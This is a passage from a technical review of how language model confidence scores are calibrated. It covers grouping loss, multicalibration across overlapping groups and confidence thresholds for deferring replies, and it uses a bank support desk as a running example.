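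The split between irreducible loss and grouping loss depends on what information we allow the ideal model. If it is given only the topic of a support question, it can do no better than score every overdraft reply 0.65. If it has the full question, the reply and the bank's terms, these settle whether each reply is right, so Q is always 1 or 0, the irreducible loss disappears and the whole 0.16 becomes grouping loss. Any estimate of a language model's grouping loss therefore depends on how the questions are described. Chen and colleagues, whose experiments are covered below, describe each question with the numbers the model uses to represent it internally.

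### Estimating a probability that nobody observes

The data include one outcome for each answer, but not Q. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.80 and 80 of them are right. Every answer might have had an 80% chance of being right. Or half might have had a 95% chance and half a 65% chance, or 80 might have been certain to be right and 20 certain to be wrong. The grouping losses in these three cases are 0, 0.0225 and 0.16, but the scores and outcomes are the same, so we can't tell the cases apart without more information about the questions.

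Even specialists sometimes overlook that calibrated scores can differ from the true probabilities of individual cases. Perez-Lebel and colleagues quote a textbook and several papers that describe the two as if they were the same. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that they match either. The same researchers construct a classifier that is calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet its scores all differ from the true probabilities.

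*Beyond Calibration* estimates part of the grouping loss by comparing groups of answers that have similar scores. The method sorts the answers by score into bins, typically 15 of them, and splits each bin in half. It fits a decision tree to the first half. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the features of each case, chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones, and each path through the tests leads to one group, or region. For neural networks, the features are the activations in the second-to-last layer. The method then applies the tree to the second half and computes the share of correct answers in each region. Using the same answers for both steps would make the differences between regions look too large, because some of the tree's splits fit only noise.

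The simplest estimate is the average squared difference between the share correct in each region and the share correct in the whole bin. This is too high, even with separate halves, because shares also differ by chance. If 200 replies all have an 80% chance of being right, dividing them into eight equal regions gives an average estimate of 0.0056, although the true grouping loss is zero. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract the expected effect of chance:

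estimate = Σ (nⱼ/n)(mⱼ − c)² − [ Σ (nⱼ/n) × mⱼ(1 − mⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) − c(1 − c)/(n − 1) ].

Here nⱼ is the number of answers in region j and mⱼ is the share of them that are correct, while n and c are the same quantities for the whole bin. If 95 of 100 password replies and 65 of 100 overdraft replies are correct, the simple estimate is 0.0225 and the corrected one is 0.0219.

The bins cause a second bias. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds different scores, and answers with a score of 0.98 should be right more often than answers with 0.91. If each score equals the true probability and the scores are spread evenly over the bin, the true probabilities in it have a variance of about 0.0008, even though there is no grouping loss. The researchers correct for this by fitting a smooth calibration curve and subtracting its variance within each bin.

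The result is a lower bound on the grouping loss, apart from sampling error. The total variance of Q at a given score is the variance between the regions plus the average variance within them. The method estimates only the variance between regions, and the variance within them can't be negative. Suppose the tree puts 80% of the desk's replies in the right region and 20% in the wrong one. Then 89% of the replies in one region and 71% in the other are correct, and the estimate is 0.09² = 0.0081, only 36% of the true grouping loss. In simulations with a known grouping loss, the bound came close to the true value when the tree made enough regions, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

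Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most classifiers had substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, one classifier, ConvNeXt, was calibrated overall but strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on another. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those used in training. They also trained a text model, BART, to recognise five topics of questions from Yahoo Answers. They found grouping loss on five new topics but no evidence of it on the original five. Grouping loss may therefore be most likely when the questions change, such as when a support desk starts taking questions about a new product.

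### Birth dates, founders and composers

Chen and colleagues were the first to estimate the grouping loss of language models that generate text. They took facts from YAGO, a database about people, organisations and creative works, and used templates to turn them into questions such as "Who founded the business Microsoft?" There were 10,000 questions about birth dates, 10,000 about the founders of businesses and 9,419 about the composers of songs. A separate language model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, marked an answer correct if it agreed with any of the answers in YAGO. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and found no mistakes. They used half of the questions for fitting and half for testing.

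Chen and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters), Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Mixtral refused to answer the birth date questions for privacy reasons. The two confidence scores were the confidence that models stated in response to Tian and colleagues' prompt for several guesses, and SelfCheckGPT, an agreement score.

Mistral's SelfCheckGPT scores for birth dates were reasonably calibrated for American and French people but very poorly calibrated for Indian and Chinese people. They were also better calibrated for well-known people, with fame measured by the number of Wikipedia pages linking to a person's page. With all three kinds of question combined, the models were more overconfident about obscure people, businesses and songs than about popular ones. In an additional test on birthplaces, Mistral did better on men than on women.

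Nationality and fame may not be the characteristics that matter most, so Chen and colleagues also used a decision tree to group questions by the model's internal representation of them. The model was underconfident on some of these groups, a problem that had not appeared in the groups chosen by hand.

The table shows their results for composers, converted to the Brier score from 0 to 1. The last two columns are explained below.

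| Model and score | Calibration loss | Grouping loss (lower bound) | Brier score | After one isotonic curve | After eight curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, stated | 0.284 | 0.011 | 0.434 | 0.150 | 0.144 |
| Mistral 7B, stated | 0.473 | 0.048 | 0.642 | 0.171 | 0.133 |
| LLaMA 7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.128 | 0.023 | 0.293 | 0.170 | 0.135 |
| LLaMA 13B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.164 | 0.007 | 0.351 | 0.187 | 0.169 |
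| Mistral 7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.095 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.270 | 0.157 | 0.146 |

The calibration loss was much larger than the grouping loss, which Chen and colleagues describe as significant. It was at least four times the estimated grouping loss in all 17 combinations of model, score and type of question, and more than ten times in 13. The worst case was Mistral's stated confidence about founders, with a calibration loss of 0.719. Mistral was nearly certain of these answers, although nearly all of them were wrong. The square root of 0.719 is about 0.85, so the scores were typically about 85 percentage points above the accuracy.

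Ordinary recalibration brings most of the improvement. A single isotonic curve lowered the Brier score by a median of 0.167 across the 17 combinations. After this recalibration, the estimated grouping loss was larger than the calibration loss in 13 of them.

### A separate curve for each group

Chen and colleagues call their remedy reconfidencing. A decision tree sorts the questions into eight groups based on the model's internal representation, and each group gets its own isotonic curve. For each new question, the system finds the group and applies that group's curve. The method needs access to the model's activations, so it won't work with most commercial models.

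Using eight curves instead of one lowered the Brier score in all 17 combinations, by a median of 0.005. The reductions ranged from 0.0002 to 0.037, with the largest for Mistral's stated confidence about composers. Separate curves can also improve the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, but Chen and colleagues do not report the AUROC, which measures this.

The estimated grouping loss also fell, in several cases to zero. For Mistral's stated confidence about composers, it was 0.046 after one curve and 0.004 after eight. This fall is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the same kind of tree, on the same representation of the questions, both to form the groups for the correction and to estimate the grouping loss. The correction therefore removes the kind of difference that the estimate measures, and the estimate doesn't detect any others. The fall in the Brier score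 is better evidence because that score doesn't depend on the tree.

The calibration curves for popularity and nationality also moved closer to the diagonal, although the researchers had not given the tree information about either. Some errors remained for particular nationalities.

Most of the gain may come from a few large differences between questions. In a further test with LLaMA 13B on composers, the Brier score fell from 0.153 with one curve to 0.133 with two groups, 0.130 with eight and 0.127 with 32, then rose to 0.130 with 64. More groups leave fewer answers for fitting each curve. Even with eight groups, the calibration loss was slightly higher than with a single curve in 13 of the 17 combinations.

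Reconfidencing had mixed results when Chen and colleagues tried it on four smaller question sets with LLaMA 13B. Compared with a single curve, it lowered the Brier score from 0.251 to 0.243 on SciQ and from 0.257 to 0.255 on TriviaQA, but raised it from 0.195 to 0.207 on TruthfulQA and from 0.148 to 0.163 on a set of medical questions. They conclude that the method suits questions about particular people and things better than open-ended ones. A lack of data may also explain the worse scores. These sets have 1,000 questions or fewer, so if the researchers split them in the same way as the YAGO questions, each of the eight curves was fitted to only about 50 or 60 answers.

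*Clustered Calibration* (2025) proposes a similar method that should work better for small groups. It fits one curve to all the answers and a separate curve to each group, with a penalty that keeps the group curves close to the overall one unless the data clearly support a difference. A question can also belong partly to several groups, and its score is then a weighted average of their corrections.

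### What a lower bound allows us to conclude

If the estimate is clearly above zero, the scores are wrong for some groups of questions even after perfect recalibration. For Mistral's stated confidence about composers, the estimate was 0.048. Its square root is about 0.22, so the true chance of a correct answer typically differs from the calibrated score by at least 22 percentage points. The median estimate over the 17 combinations was 0.004, or about 7 points. Errors of this size can matter near a deferral threshold, even when the calibration loss was ten times as large before recalibration.

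A small estimate of the grouping loss is much less informative than a large one. The tree may have missed the groups that matter, and because the grouping loss is an average over all questions, a small group hardly affects it. Suppose 2% of the questions come from a group whose answers are right 30 percentage points less often than other answers with the same score. This adds only about 0.0018 to the grouping loss. Mistral's SelfCheckGPT scores for birth dates had an estimated grouping loss of just 0.001, yet they were very poorly calibrated for Indian and Chinese people. A bank that wants reliable scores for particular groups of customers should therefore check those groups directly. Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once.

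Comparing two models' estimates is also risky. The bound may be close to the true grouping loss for one model and far below it for another, so the model with the higher estimate doesn't necessarily have the higher grouping loss. The estimates are also noisy. Correcting scores with an isotonic curve can't reduce the true grouping loss, because the curve only keeps scores apart or merges them. Yet in Chen and colleagues' results, the estimate fell after this correction in six of the 17 combinations. For Mixtral on composers, it fell from 0.006 to 0.003, so a difference of this size between two models is weak evidence that their grouping losses differ.

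Researchers would need an upper bound on grouping loss to show that a model has little of it, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues leave that bound to future work. Varoquaux mentions a later estimator that approaches the true grouping loss as the amount of data grows.

### Evidence from newer models

Chen and colleagues tested models that are now several years old. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) looked for similar errors in twelve language models on four sets of questions. For each question, they estimate Q − S, the true probability of a correct answer minus the model's score. A positive value means the model is underconfident, and a negative value means it is overconfident. The average of (Q − S)² is the epistemic loss, so they are looking for calibration loss and grouping loss together.

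They train a small neural network to map each question to a point in space, so that questions with similar errors lie close together. The estimate for a new question is the average of Y − S over nearby training questions, with the nearest ones counting most. Training favours large local averages, which the network could also produce by isolating each question and fitting its individual outcome. The researchers prevent this by penalising questions with too few neighbours.

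They first tested the method on artificial data with three groups of cases, one overconfident, one underconfident and one calibrated. The errors cancelled out, so the reliability diagram for all the cases looked nearly perfect. The method wasn't given the group each case belonged to, but its error estimates for new cases had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that language models' calibration often, but not always, differed between kinds of question. Some models were overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount across a whole set of questions, which a single curve can mostly correct. Others had large regions of both overconfidence and underconfidence. For these models, correcting each question by its local estimate reduced the error in the worst regions more than isotonic regression or temperature scaling did. This fits Chen and colleagues'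 results, in which the gain from separate curves ranged from almost nothing to 0.037. However, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method identifies groups without using labels such as nationality, so it doesn't directly test whether newer models still have poorly calibrated scores for Indian and Chinese people.

Dey and colleagues tested several language models in October 2026, including on questions that differed from those used for fitting. They found that predictors that used more than the confidence score could estimate correctness better, but that converting their estimates back into a single curve on the original score could lose the gain. They also offer a statistical test for whether, after a correction, similar questions still tend to have errors in the same direction. The test counts several answers to one prompt as a single observation, because such answers often share a mistake. A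 support desk could run it on its marked replies before trusting a recalibrated score. As with the decision tree, the result depends on how the desk measures similarity, so a negative result rules out only the patterns that this measure can detect.

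## Can confidence be calibrated group by group?

Fitting a separate calibration curve to each group, as Chen and colleagues did for eight groups, works when every question belongs to exactly one group. But at the support desk, a business customer's question about an overdraft belongs to two groups, and the overdraft curve may give it a different score from the business-customer curve. Multicalibration is designed for groups that overlap in this way.

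### From average calibration to every single question

This table lists the possible guarantees from weakest to strongest. S is again the score, and Y is the outcome (1 if right).

| Guarantee | Requirement for every score p |
|---|---|
| Average calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = p) = p over all replies |
| Calibration within disjoint groups | The same within each group, where every reply belongs to one group |
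| Multicalibration | The same within each group on a list, where a reply can belong to several |
| Calibration for every question | Each reply's score equals that reply's own chance of being right |

Multiaccuracy is a weaker group guarantee that requires only that the average score in each group equal the group's accuracy. Suppose half the overdraft replies score 0.9 and half score 0.5, but 70% of each half are right. The average score is 0.7, so the scores satisfy multiaccuracy for this group, although each is off by 20 percentage points.

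Overlapping groups can be made disjoint by treating every combination as its own group, but ten yes-or-no properties make 1,024 combinations, most with too few replies to check. Multicalibration requires calibration only on the ten original groups, so it doesn't guarantee calibration within a particular combination unless someone adds that combination to the list.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that learning the correct confidence score for every question would generally take data on every possible question. A support desk can't collect that data, because it sees most questions only once in exactly the same words, and one outcome isn't enough to estimate the chance of a right answer. The desk has to assume that some questions are alike enough to share the same chance, and deciding which ones are alike amounts to choosing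 groups.

Even group guarantees hold only approximately in practice. Detommaso and colleagues measure a group's error as the average squared gap between score and share correct within the group, and they allow an error of up to

α / (the group's share of all replies).

The tolerance α is the same for every group, so smaller groups can have larger errors and still meet it. If α is 0.002, confidence scores can be off by about 6 percentage points on average in a group with half the replies (the square root of 0.002/0.5), and by about 32 points in a group with 2% of them.

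### The algorithm, with two updates

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. It proves that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that this predictor is only slightly more complicated than a description of the groups. The basic algorithm, iterative grouped histogram binning, works on replies that someone has marked right or wrong:

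1. Round all scores to a grid, such as hundredths.
2. For each group and each score level, find the gap between the score and the share correct. Square it and multiply by the share of all replies that have this score and belong to this group.
3. Take the group and score level with the largest result, and move those scores to the share correct.
4. Round again, and repeat from step 2 until every group is within the tolerance.

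Suppose the desk's model gives each of 1,000 replies a score of 0.90. The three groups on the list are all replies, overdraft questions and business customers.

| Replies | Number | Share correct | Start | After update 1 | After update 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, personal customers | 400 | 0.925 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Passwords, business customers | 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
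| Overdrafts, personal customers | 400 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Overdrafts, business customers | 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

At the start, 80% of all replies are right, compared with 70% of overdraft replies and 65% of replies to business customers. Step 2 gives 1 × 0.10² = 0.01 for all replies, 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02 for overdraft replies and 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.0125 for replies to business customers. Overdraft replies have the largest value, so the algorithm sets the confidence of all 500 of them to 0.70.

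The largest error is now among business customers with a score of 0.70. Only half of these 100 replies are right, which gives an error of 0.1 × 0.20² = 0.004, so the second update lowers their score to 0.50. The overdraft replies still at 0.70 are right 75% of the time, a smaller error that the business customers' low accuracy had hidden. With a tolerance of 0.002, the algorithm stops here. With a smaller tolerance, it would also correct these replies.

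Apart from rounding, each update lowers the Brier score on the marked replies by the amount from step 2. In this example, it falls from 0.170 to 0.150 and then to 0.146. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. A single correction for all replies would have moved every confidence score to 0.80, giving a Brier score of 0.160.

The system needs the updates to score new replies, so *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores them in a list and applies them in order. If a reply to a business customer's overdraft question had a raw score of 0.90, the updates would lower it to 0.70 and then to 0.50.

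### Groups from clusters and from the model's own labels

Detommaso and colleagues applied this method to language models. Medical or credit records include characteristics such as age and sex, but a question to a chatbot is only text, so the researchers had to create the groups.

One approach uses a text encoder to turn each question into a list of numbers, then clusters questions with similar numbers. The clustering also takes the model's confidence score into account, and a question can belong partly to several clusters. The other approach uses a language model to label each question, for instance by whether it is about mathematics or needs at least high-school knowledge. These labels are easier to understand, but they require extra model calls for every new question.

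The basic algorithm tends to overfit, because it keeps correcting small sets of replies whose share correct depends partly on chance. Detommaso and colleagues made three changes:

- An update covers all scores in a group above or below some level, instead of one level, so more replies contribute to each estimate.
- It fits a curve like Platt scaling to those scores, instead of shifting them all by the same amount.
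- The algorithm stops when the Brier score on separate validation data stops falling, or when the next update would cover too few replies.

The wider score ranges helped most. On MMLU, they lowered the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.227, and all the changes together lowered it to 0.225. Fitting curves without the wider ranges worsened it to 0.260.

The experiments used six sets of questions and four models with up to 13 billion parameters, including Mistral-7B. For each question, the researchers took the candidate answer with the highest P(True) score. They fitted the corrections on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table gives Brier scores averaged over the four models, using groups formed by clustering. "Regression" is a logistic regression that combines the P(True) score with a constant for each group.

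| Method | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| One curve, no groups | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Basic multicalibration | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Modified multicalibration | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| Regression | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |

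Most of the improvement comes from the single curve, although Detommaso and colleagues conclude that the group methods are superior on all the question sets. Modified multicalibration improves on that curve by at most 0.004, and not at all on OpenBookQA or MathQA. The basic algorithm is worse than the single curve on all six sets. On MathQA, 0.173 is about what a constant score would achieve if 22% of the answers were right, a rate that fits the paper's other figures, so no method's scores seem to contain any useful signal there.

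The Brier score is an average, so it could hide larger gains on particular topics. In another test, Detommaso and colleagues formed groups from the model's own labels and measured the error within each of MMLU's 16 actual topics. The average error across topics was 0.091 for the raw scores, 0.027 after using a single curve and 0.023 after modified multicalibration. Modified multicalibration had a lower error than the single curve on every topic, most clearly on security (0.024 against 0.038). But on the miscellaneous questions its error was 0.030, higher than the 0.026 of the raw scores.

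### Calibration within a partition

*QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores* (Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2024) aims to calibrate confidence within disjoint groups of question-answer pairs. DistilBERT, a small text encoder, turns each pair into 768 numbers. A kd-tree then groups similar pairs by repeatedly splitting the data on one of these numbers at a time.

The paper proposes two corrections, QA binning and scaling QA binning. QA binning takes answers already marked right or wrong, sorts those in each group by confidence score, and divides them into bins of about equal size. It then replaces each score with the fraction of answers in its bin that are correct. This overfits when groups are small. Scaling QA binning therefore first fits a logistic curve for each group, also drawing on data from the other groups, so that the curve for a group with little data stays close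 to the overall curve. It then bins a second set of answers, using the curves' predictions instead of the right-or-wrong marks.

The corrections come with a guarantee that makes no assumption about how scores and outcomes are distributed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every bin of every group is at most

√( ln(2N / (bδ)) / (2(b − 1)) ) + ν.

N is the number of marked answers, b is the minimum number per bin, and ν is the largest error that imperfect marks or fitted curves introduce. With correct marks, ν is zero for QA binning. The basic version also assumes that no two scores are equal, which is rarely true of stated confidence, but breaking ties at random solves this with almost no downside.

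Suppose the desk has 5,000 correctly marked replies and accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. With 50 replies per bin, a size the paper suggests as an example, the error is only guaranteed to be at most 0.29, which is too large to be useful for setting a threshold. The actual error would usually be much smaller, but the guarantee has to hold for every bin at once. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 400 replies per bin. The desk would then have enough replies for only 12 bins, or four groups with three score levels each.

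The experiments used confidence scores stated by Mistral and Gemma on five sets of questions, and Llama 3.1 graded the answers. They measured the average absolute gap between score and accuracy within each group and score level. Over the 12 combinations of model and prompt on MMLU, SciQ and TriviaQA, the gap averages 0.49 for the raw scores, 0.24 after Platt scaling and 0.18 after scaling QA binning with separate curves. The group method has a smaller gap than Platt scaling in all 12 combinations.

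Some of the other baselines' errors look implausibly high. Ordinary histogram binning, for example, has an error as high as 0.486 on SciQ. A score that is calibrated on average can be that far off only if nearly all the answers in each group are right or nearly all are wrong. Errors would then be very easy to predict, which the paper's other results don't show. More likely, some groups had very few test answers at each score level, which inflates the measured gap.

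Manggala and colleagues also report better results when a system answers only if its confidence score is above a threshold. Their measure averages accuracy over evenly spaced thresholds, so it depends on both the size of the scores and their order. The measure fell from 0.255 to 0.126 for Mistral's stated percentages on MMLU after Platt scaling, even though Platt scaling normally keeps the order. On this measure, scaling QA binning did better than the raw scores in five of the 12 combinations, worse in five and the same in two.

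### Generated code

Groups help more when they are strongly related to accuracy, as they are for computer programs. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, grouped programs by complexity, length and programming language. They generated ten solutions to each problem with three open models and counted a solution as correct if it passed all its tests. The raw score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, including those of any written reasoning. They kept all solutions to a problem in the same data split, so the methods couldn't gain from seeing a test problem during fitting.

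The table shows the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the method's Brier score to the Brier score from always predicting the overall accuracy. Zero means the method does no better than that constant prediction, and higher is better. The "Group constants" method adds a fixed amount to the confidence score for each group a program belongs to.

| Problems and model | Raw | Platt | Group constants | Basic multicalibration | Modified multicalibration |
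|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | −0.543 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.232 | 0.480 |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS | −0.075 | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.412 | 0.764 |
| MultiPL-E, Qwen3-Coder | −0.350 | 0.064 | 0.304 | −0.237 | 0.221 |
| MultiPL-E, GPT-OSS | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.115 | −1.856 | 0.103 |
| MultiPL-E, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.242 | −0.747 | 0.151 |
| McEval, Qwen3-Coder | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.297 | −0.122 | 0.317 |
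| McEval, GPT-OSS | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.251 | −0.038 | 0.258 |
| McEval, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.670 | 0.093 | 0.447 | −0.039 | 0.479 |

Modified multicalibration did better than Platt scaling in all eight cases, with an average skill of 0.35 against 0.15. The basic algorithm did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight, so the overfitting that Detommaso and colleagues found is not limited to their data.

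The gain was largest for GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench, possibly because groups based on code length could pick out many of the answers that contained no executable code. Campos and colleagues report that most of this model's failures were of this kind. A program that checks whether there is any code could also pick out many of them. When the researchers left out such cases for Qwen3-Coder, modified multicalibration still had a skill of 0.416, compared with 0.278 for histogram binning without groups.

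Used alone, grouping by programming language helped most and grouping by complexity helped least. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs, the raw scores were typically wrong by 75 percentage points. Platt scaling reduced the error to 50 points, and multicalibration reduced it to 19. For Lua, Platt scaling did as well as multicalibration.

Adding group constants alone worked about as well as the full algorithm, with an average skill of 0.36. Detommaso and colleagues' regression also matched their multicalibration method on the Brier score. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from knowing which groups an answer belongs to. The full algorithm's advantage is calibration within each group, and Campos and colleagues found that it had the lowest calibration error for most groups.

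### Groups based on the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to form groups. A second language model reads the reasoning and answers questions about it, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently.

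Such groups can reveal calibration errors that grouping by topic misses. After multicalibration by topic, Qwen3-8B's answers about computer security with scores between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with a mean score of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But only 50.0% of the answers whose reasoning included several plausible options were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This example uses fewer than 100 answers, but the results on four full question sets, given as Brier scores in the table, are consistent with it.

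| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| None (histogram binning) | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Ordinary recalibration again brought the largest improvement. Adding groups lowered the Brier score by a further 0.025 to 0.046, far more than in the experiments of Detommaso and colleagues. On three of the four sets, most of this further reduction came from the reasoning groups. Even without information about topics, these groups calibrated scores within topics better than histogram binning did. In all six topics that Fedorova and colleagues show in detail, high scores were too high when the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it didn't.

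The method requires only that features of the written reasoning correlate with errors, not that the reasoning faithfully describe how the model reached its answer. Because these results compare different sets of groups, they show the value of the extra information, but not whether multicalibration uses it better than a simple regression would.

### Who chooses the groups, and how many labels they need

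Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. A bank may need reliable scores for business customers whether or not this improves the average, so someone at the bank has to put that group on the list. Other groups, such as answers with hesitant reasoning, are worth including only if they make the scores more accurate. Fedorova and colleagues prove that an extra group can lower the Brier score only if it changes which corrections the algorithm makes. They also give an example of an informative group that doesn't help, so a developer has to test each addition.

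No one has to name the groups in advance when they come from clustering, a tree, or Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's method, which searches for regions where the scores are wrong. But a promise that scores are calibrated in "cluster 14" means little to a customer, and it doesn't cover business customers unless they happen to fall into one cluster. The system must also identify which groups a new question belongs to before it can apply the correction.

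Language is one grouping worth listing for any service with international customers. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites earlier findings that calibration is worse in languages with little training data, and that adding marked examples in several languages only partly corrects this. *Beyond the Final Layer* instead uses a method called LACE, which chooses for each language which of the model's layers to read the confidence from.

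Every group on the list needs enough marked replies at each score level. To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, the desk needs roughly 250 marked replies, so five score levels in one group take about 1,250. Overlap reduces the total, because one marked reply counts towards every group it belongs to. The desk should deliberately mark more replies from rare groups. If 2% of questions come from business customers, it would have to mark about 62,500 randomly chosen replies to get 1,250 for that group.

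A language model can mark answers more cheaply, but its mistakes affect the scores. If its marks shift measured accuracy by up to 0.1, Manggala and colleagues' guarantee adds 0.1 to the error bound, however much data is used. To guarantee a total error of 0.15, the support desk would need more than 1,000 such marks per bin, compared with about 250 correct ones. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tries to correct for imperfect labels. In a simulation where the researchers knew how the labels were produced, the error of their estimates fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. To use this method, the desk would first have to find out what kinds of mistakes its grader makes.

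### When the questions change

Scores calibrated separately for each group stay calibrated when the mix of groups changes, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. In the worked example, 90% of password replies and 70% of overdraft replies were right, and half the questions were about each. If overdraft questions rise to 80% of the total, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. A desk that gives every reply a score of 0.80 would then have scores 6 percentage points too high on average, while separate scores of 0.90 for password replies and 0.70 for overdraft replies would still be calibrated.

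Scores calibrated by group don't stay calibrated if the bank changes its overdraft terms and the model keeps describing the old ones. The group's accuracy has changed, so the desk needs new marked replies. A new product is harder to handle because its questions may not fit any existing group. Manggala and colleagues use an overall correction for questions that fall outside their tree, and they acknowledge that a fixed set of groups may not suit a growing range of questions. The guarantees of Detommaso and colleagues cover only questions drawn in the same way as the marked ones, so they exclude prompts designed to fool the system.

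Groups based on reasoning may transfer better to new question sets than groups based on topic, since hesitation can be a warning sign on any subject. Fedorova and colleagues applied each correction to the question sets it was not fitted on. Every correction worked best on the set it was fitted on, but those that used reasoning groups, with or without topics, also worked well on the others.

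## What does miscalibration do to a system that defers below a threshold?

If a support desk sends only replies above a confidence threshold, miscalibrated scores can make it send replies that it should have deferred. Recalibration can prevent much of this, but ordinary recalibration doesn't make the scores better at separating right replies from wrong ones.

### The risk-coverage curve

Raising the threshold lowers a system's coverage (the share of questions it answers itself) and usually its selective risk (the error rate on those questions). *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) calls this the risk-coverage trade-off. The risk-coverage curve shows every combination of risk and coverage that a set of scores allows.

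*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) draws the curve by sorting n marked answers from most to least confident and computing the error rate among the first i answers, for each i from 1 to n. The area under the curve is the average of these n error rates, and a smaller area is better.

The table shows the curve for the 1,000 support desk replies from the first reliability diagram, treating all replies in a bin as if they had the same score.

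| Lowest score sent | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 20.0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 23.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 25.6% | 19.7% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 26.8% | 24.7% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 27.7% | 27.7% |

The last column uses a standard of comparison from *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025), a perfect ranking that puts every right reply before every wrong one. The desk's model got 723 replies right, so a perfect ranking would let it send 72.3% of replies without an error. With the actual scores, one in five of the replies it sends is wrong even at 50% coverage.

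Models often state the same few confidence values, and the resulting ties complicate the curve. If 300 answers all score 0.95, sorting puts them in an arbitrary order, and the area under the curve depends on that order. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) averages over all possible orders of the tied answers. In practice, a threshold has to defer all 300 or none of them.

### Choosing a threshold from costs

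Suppose a wrong reply costs the desk 10, a deferral costs 1 and a right reply costs nothing. If a reply has a probability p of being right, sending it has an expected cost of 10(1 − p). The desk should send it if

10(1 − p) ≤ 1, or p ≥ 0.9.

In general, the threshold is

(cost of an error − cost of a deferral) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer).

Researchers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states the rule as a limit on the acceptable chance of an error, which here is 1/10. The cost of a deferral should include any mistakes by the person who takes over. If staff get 3% of the deferred questions wrong, a deferral costs 1 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.3, and the threshold falls to 0.87.

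The rule assumes that a reply's score equals the probability that the reply is right. If replies scored 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, the desk sends them because it expects an average cost of 0.5 each. Their average cost is instead 2.5, compared with 1 if the desk had deferred them.

Underconfidence also costs money. If replies with a score of 0.85 are right 98% of the time, the desk defers them at a cost of 1 each when sending them would have cost 0.2. In both cases, the loss per reply is

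10 × |true probability − 0.9|,

which gives 1.5 for the overconfident replies and 0.8 for the underconfident ones. A needless deferral can never lose more than 1, but a reply that the desk wrongly sends can lose up to 9. Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident, so their errors tend to be of the more expensive kind.

Miscalibration doesn't affect the decision to defer if the score and the true probability are on the same side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. At the desk, a score of 0.99 for replies that are right 93% of the time is harmless. A score of 0.91 for replies that are right 89% of the time changes the decision, but the loss is only 0.1 per reply. The large losses come from replies that have high scores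 but a much lower chance of being right.

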